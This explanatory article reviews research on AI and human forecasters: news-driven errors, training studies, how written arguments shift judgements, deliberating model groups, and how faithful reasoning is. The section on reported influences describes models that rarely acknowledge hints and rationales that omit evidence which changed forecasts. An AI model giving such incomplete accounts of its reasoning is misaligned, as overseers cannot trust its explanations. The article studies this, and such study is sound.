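- **Recency bias:** the model gives too much weight to the latest news. One model correctly expected the S&P 500 share index not to be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025. It changed its mind after reading about record highs and optimistic analysts.
- **Overweighting rumours:** the model treats a possibility as a plan. After reading that American tariffs on China were "likely" to reach 150%, one model wrongly predicted that they would exceed that level by the end of June.
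- **Definition drift:** the news changes what the model thinks the question means. A question asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took this to be an academic programme and correctly said yes. The news extracts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it answered a question about that instead.

Definition drift is the easiest of the three to confirm, because a reader can see that the model's reasoning is about the wrong event even before knowing how the question resolved. The S&P 500 case is much less clear, because the model's probability rose from 34% to 54% and a reader can't tell from one day's share prices which figure was more reasonable.

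News also looks better in the averages than in the examples. Combining the figures for all four models gives an accuracy of 63.7% without news and 62.2% with it. With news, accuracy rose on finance (from 47% to 59%) and sport (from 52% to 59%), but fell on entertainment (from 63% to 49%) and technology (from 68% to 58%). The example of recency bias therefore comes from a subject in which news generally helped. Karkar and Chopra do not report how often each error occurred. With only 25 questions per subject, some of these differences may be due to chance.

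The reported Brier scores appear to contain a mistake. Without news, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities matched its yes-or-no answers, the worst possible score would be 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The models were prompted for a "confidence" from 0 to 1, and they may sometimes have given their confidence in a No answer when the scoring formula required the probability of Yes. The accuracy figures do not have this problem.

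### Public rationales for a fuller test

Someone who wants to test arguments without relying on hindsight could start with the AI forecasts of American politics that Bright Line Watch published in summer 2026. Its website shows the rationales from three systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, next to forecasts from the Metaculus community and, for six of the events, from experts. Questions stay on the site after they are resolved or cancelled, so readers can still find the forecasts that missed.

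An analyst could extract the arguments from these rationales, group them and publish the groups before the remaining questions resolve. Because the three systems answered many of the same questions, the analyst could also see which considerations all of them used or left out. The site has experts' probabilities but not their reasons, so experts could supply a separate list of considerations.

The Metaculus forecasts on the site are from August 11, so the community had up to eight more weeks of news than the AI systems. A fair comparison would use the community's forecast from the day each AI system made its own.

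Bright Line Watch also shows a version of the expert forecasts corrected for pessimism. Such a correction can remove a shared bias without identifying the argument behind it. But if experts later abandon that argument, the same correction will make their forecasts too optimistic.

All the questions concern one country's politics. If an argument did badly on them, an analyst would need to test it on other countries or in later years before calling it a shared blind spot.

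## Experiments on whether the written argument moves the forecast

The score of an argument family shows whether its argument accompanied accurate forecasts, but not whether the argument produced them. A forecaster may settle on 80% because a truce feels solid, then look up a list of past ceasefires to justify the number. If the list is a poor guide, the family will score badly. But correcting the list won't improve the forecast, because the forecaster would say 80% anyway and find another reason.

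To learn whether an argument moves forecasts, researchers have to change something and see whether the forecasts change too.

### Training courses

During the 2011–2015 tournament, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its forecasters to a training course or to no course. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Because assignment was random, differences in talent are unlikely to explain the gain. However, the analysis left out people who answered 30 questions or fewer in a year, so the groups may not have been fully comparable if training affected who kept forecasting.

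The gain is hard to trace to any one lesson. In the first year, one of the two courses covered comparison classes, averaging and statistical models, and improved accuracy by 10%. The other taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and improved accuracy by 11%. Both sets of lessons may have been useful, or any course may encourage people to take more care. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often that year, which accounted for roughly a sixth of the gain.

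In the same study, explanations that forecasters labelled as post-mortems in the fourth year were associated with worse accuracy. Chang and colleagues think this is because people usually write a post-mortem after a bad miss. An analyst who looked only at the scores might wrongly conclude that post-mortems hurt accuracy and advise forecasters to stop reviewing their mistakes.

Karvetski and colleagues used the same random assignment to test how training affected the rationales. They compared 214 trained forecasters with 199 untrained ones, all new to the tournament that season. The trained group wrote more (42.5 words on average, against 29.0). After adjusting for length and for testing fifty markers, the trained group still scored higher on five of them, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts, habits the course had taught.

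The course had changed what people wrote, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the comparison could have missed a small gain. Chang and colleagues also used a different sample, which included returning forecasters and was limited to people with more than 30 questions, whose average scores are less affected by luck.

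Even a clear gain from a course would not isolate the effect of any one argument, because the course teaches many habits at once and none of them is a claim about a particular truce.

### Ready-made arguments

A more direct test is to show people an argument and see whether their judgement changes. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer to 100 common-sense questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The team collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from 17 AI models.

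One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was a bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this answer by saying that people in many households share bedrooms, which is true but gives no new information about the person in the question.

The table shows how average ratings changed on one of the two question sets, compared with ratings made without any argument.

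| Raters | Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Right | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| People | Wrong | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI models | Right | +0.25 | −1.74 | −0.54 |
| OpenAI models | Wrong | +1.03 | −0.76 | +0.25 |
| Other models | Right | +0.31 | −1.21 | −0.36 |
| Other models | Wrong | +0.92 | −0.47 | +0.30 |

People rated right answers lower after reading an argument in their favour. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is no more than plausible. Another possible reason is that the human ratings without an argument came from an earlier study with different raters. Comparing ratings after arguments for and against an answer is safer, because the team collected both sets itself. People rated right answers 3.91 after an argument for them and 3.28 after an argument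 against them. For wrong answers, the ratings were 2.86 after an argument for and 1.96 after an argument against.

A written argument can move a judgement by more than half a point on a five-point scale without adding any evidence. It can also move it in the wrong direction. Reading both arguments narrowed the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.94 points to 1.46 for people, and from 2.06 to 1.27 for the OpenAI models. An analyst who finds that an argument moves forecasts therefore still has to check whether it moves them towards the truth.

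Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, make the same distinction for forecasts. They describe experiments in which people make a forecast, see others' opinions and may then revise it. In their own experiment, group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, but not how much the forecasts improved.

### Models that read one another's reasons

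In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether AI models forecast more accurately after reading one another's arguments. They used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, all published after the models' training data ended. The models worked in groups of three. Some groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. Each model first forecast the question independently, then read all three forecasts with the reasoning behind them, criticised the arguments and gave a new forecast.

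The models also received background facts that another AI model had summarised from Metaculus comments. In half the conditions every model saw all the facts, and in the other half each saw a different part. The researchers scored the median of each group's forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.69.

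| Group | Facts | Before reading | After reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| One model, three copies | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| One model, three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, and groups of one model got slightly worse. Schneider and Schramm speculate that copies of a model share its biases, so reading each other's reasons gives them no outside view. If so, 65 copies of one bot would be unlikely to correct a shared bias this way.

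The evidence is suggestive but not strong. With four tests, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, but the lowest is 0.017. The researchers also tested each row separately, although their conclusion depends on the difference between rows. For shared facts, the two changes differ by 0.040. If the groups' results are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.016, so the difference is probably not due to chance. For split facts, the difference is 0.030 with a standard error of about 0.027, so it could easily be due to chance.

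Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the arguments. The models received one another's probabilities as well as their reasons, so they could have improved by moving towards the others' numbers without using the reasons. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some groups only the numbers, some only the reasons and some both.

Schneider and Schramm also found that the background facts made no significant difference to accuracy before the models read each other's forecasts. This surprised them, and they suspect that the short summaries had lost important details. But the estimates are too rough to show whether the facts help. In the mixed groups, all the facts together lowered log loss by 0.038, with a standard error of 0.039, so the true improvement could be much larger than the 0.020 from reading one another's forecasts.

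### Whether models report what influenced them

Experiments like these show that someone else's argument can change a person's judgement. Whether a forecaster's own written reasons produced the forecast is a separate question, and researchers have studied it mainly in AI models, which they can rerun.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* divides it into three parts. Applied to a forecast, the definitions in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) are roughly as follows:

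- **Sufficiency:** the written reasoning determines the forecast.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the forecast.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning would change the forecast.

Suppose the prompt mentions that a famous forecaster said 80%, and a model writes about the list of ceasefires and also says 80%. If the model copied the forecaster, its reasoning is incomplete, and deleting the list would not change its forecast. The reasoning would still look sufficient, because a reader could work out the forecast from the list.

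A common way to test whether a model's written reasoning is complete is to include a hint about the answer in the prompt. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint has influenced it, and researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to the review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason step by step acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

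Tests of necessity alter or remove the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer may not have depended on the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several such tests, including inserting a mistake, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, and asking for the answer with no reasoning. Results vary with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when it is necessary for getting the answer, but also that models often keep writing out reasoning long after the answer is settled.

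Forecasting may be closer to the second case. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model questions with relevant news articles. They let it reason normally in some runs and made it answer immediately in others. The immediate answer matched its usual answer on 67% of the main test questions, and its confidence with and without reasoning was strongly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.90). Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

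This result suggests that the wording of the model's rationale is a poor guide to what caused its forecast. Arguments may still have played a part, because the same considerations might have influenced the model as it read the articles, before it wrote anything. The result may differ for forecasting agents that search for their own evidence, since what they write early on can determine what they look up next.

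### Removing and inserting evidence

Sarfati and colleagues also changed the evidence, using a smaller version of the same model. They took 354 questions, removed one news article at a time and ran each version of the prompt three times. They compared the average probability with and without the article, and measured how much more the wording of the reasoning changed than it usually does from run to run.

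In 460 of 1,303 cases, removing an article moved the average probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Across all cases, the size of the change in probability correlated only weakly with the change in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.22). An analyst who sorted this model's rationales into families would therefore miss some of the evidence that affected its forecasts.

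The 23% is uncertain for three reasons. First, an average of three runs is noisy. If the model's probability varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, roughly 35% of removals would seem to move it by more than 5 points even if no article had any effect, which matches the observed 460 of 1,303. In such cases, the reasoning would be expected to stay the same. Second, the measure of wording could miss the loss of a single important sentence from a long text. Third, the questions called for a short answer rather than Yes or No, so the probability was the model's confidence in its own answer. Removing an article could have changed the answer without changing that confidence.

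In a second experiment, the team inserted one misleading article, written by an AI model, into the prompts for 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it on another 14.7%, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. So the forecaster nearly always mentioned the inserted article in its rationale. But it accepted almost any plausible article, so its use of a point is weak evidence that the point is sound.

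### Removing a step of reasoning

Removing an article also removes every argument that a forecaster might have drawn from it. To test a single argument, researchers can change the reasoning instead. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes the basic method. Researchers keep the model's reasoning the same up to a chosen sentence. In one set of runs the model continues from that sentence, and in the other it first writes a new sentence to replace it. If the final answers differ between the two sets, the sentence influenced the answer. The estimates become unreliable when few of the replacement sentences, say fewer than ten, differ in meaning from the original.

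*Thought Branches* (2025) also points out that a model often restates an idea after it has been deleted. If an analyst deletes the ninth ceasefire forecaster's sentence about ammunition, the model may write it again two sentences later. The forecast would then hardly move, and the argument would look unimportant even though the model had kept using it. *Thought Branches* therefore measures a sentence's effect only when its content stays out of the whole trace, and counts how many deletions that takes.

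### An experiment for argument families

An analyst could combine parts of these methods to test one argument at a time, such as the argument that a truce without monitors should be compared only with past unmonitored truces.

1. **Choose the argument.** Arguments that come up in some forecasts and not in others are good candidates. One rationale is not enough to find them. Reber and colleagues found that the cruxes in a single forecast covered only 28.6% of those that emerged from comparing all nine forecasts of a basketball game. Arguments that nobody made have to come from an outside list.
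2. **Fix the evidence.** Every run reads the same file and has no web search. Reber and colleagues did this for basketball by having an agent write scouting reports on each team once and reusing them in every forecast. The ceasefire file would contain the list of fifty truces, show which had monitors, and state that the new one has none.
3. **Vary one thing.** Some runs get only the file. Others also get a sentence making the argument. A third set gets a sentence of similar length on the same subject that shouldn't matter, because any added text might move a forecast.
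4. **Repeat.** If forecasts vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 8 points. With 50 runs in each set it falls to 2 points.
5. **Score after resolution.** The analyst records the forecasts before the outcomes are known and compares the Brier scores afterwards.

The monitors must be in the file for every run. Otherwise the experiment would test the effect of a new fact rather than the effect of an argument about facts the model already had.

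Suppose the analyst does this for ten new truces without monitors, and four of them hold:

| Added to the file | Average forecast | Brier score of that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 0.38 |
| An irrelevant sentence about monitors' uniforms | 76% | 0.37 |
| The argument about monitors | 50% | 0.25 |

The argument lowers the forecast by 26 points compared with the irrelevant sentence, and improves the Brier score by 0.12. The 50 runs are enough to establish the change in the forecast but not the improvement in the score, because luck in the ten outcomes alone could give the score difference a standard deviation of up to 0.08. Reducing that uncertainty would require testing more truces, since more runs on the same ten wouldn't help.

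The model will mention monitors in some runs even without the added argument. It's better to keep these runs, because the model may mention monitors mainly when a truce looks shaky, and discarding them would make the comparison unfair. The analyst can then count how often the argument appears. If it appears in 90% of the rationales when the analyst inserts it and 25% when they don't, the insertion caused it to appear in 65% of runs. Dividing the 26-point difference by 0.65 gives an effect of 40 points in those runs. This assumes that the inserted sentence affects a forecast only if the rationale uses it. The silent cases in Sarfati and colleagues' work make that assumption doubtful.

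Adding an argument and removing it can also change the forecast by different amounts. A model might give a truce a 60% chance with no arguments, 75% with either the ammunition shortage or the snow-covered roads, and 78% with both. Adding the ammunition argument on its own raises the forecast by 15 points, but removing it from a rationale with both lowers the forecast by only 3. Both figures are correct, but the analyst has to run all four combinations to see that the two arguments overlap.

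A cheaper option is to build a forecaster whose use of each piece of evidence is explicit. In *LEAP* (2026), a language model judges each item of evidence separately, and a formula combines the judgements into a forecast. For the ceasefire list, the calculation could go like this. Of the 40 truces that held, 4 had no monitors (10%), and of the 10 that collapsed, 6 had none (60%). A lack of monitors is thus one-sixth as common among truces that held. The overall rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that a truce will hold, and:

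4 × 1/6 = 2/3

Odds of 2 to 3 are a 40% chance, so the calculation shows that the missing monitors lowered the forecast from 80% to 40%. With several items of evidence, the analyst has to allow for overlap between them, or the formula will count the same evidence twice. The calculation explains only the formula's forecast, not why a person or a model writing freely said 80%.

### Questions the experiment would leave open

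An inserted sentence works like advice, which models readily follow. The 40-point effect would show how much the argument can change a model's forecast when the model reads it, but not how much it changed the forecasts of those who thought of it themselves.

Giving the agents a fixed set of evidence also removes one of the main ways arguments matter, which is by leading forecasters to look for more evidence. A forecaster who thinks of monitors, for example, will look up past truces that had none, and may find that several collapsed within a week. A second version of the experiment could measure this effect by letting the agents search, but the two versions would measure different things.

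People are harder to test because they can't forget an argument and forecast again. An organiser could instead show the argument to a random half of the forecasters on each question. With nine forecasters per truce, the groups would be too small to compare on any one question, so the organiser would need a tournament with many participants or many similar questions. Even then, the experiment would measure the argument's effect only on future forecasters who read it, so it could not establish why four people had already forecast 80%.
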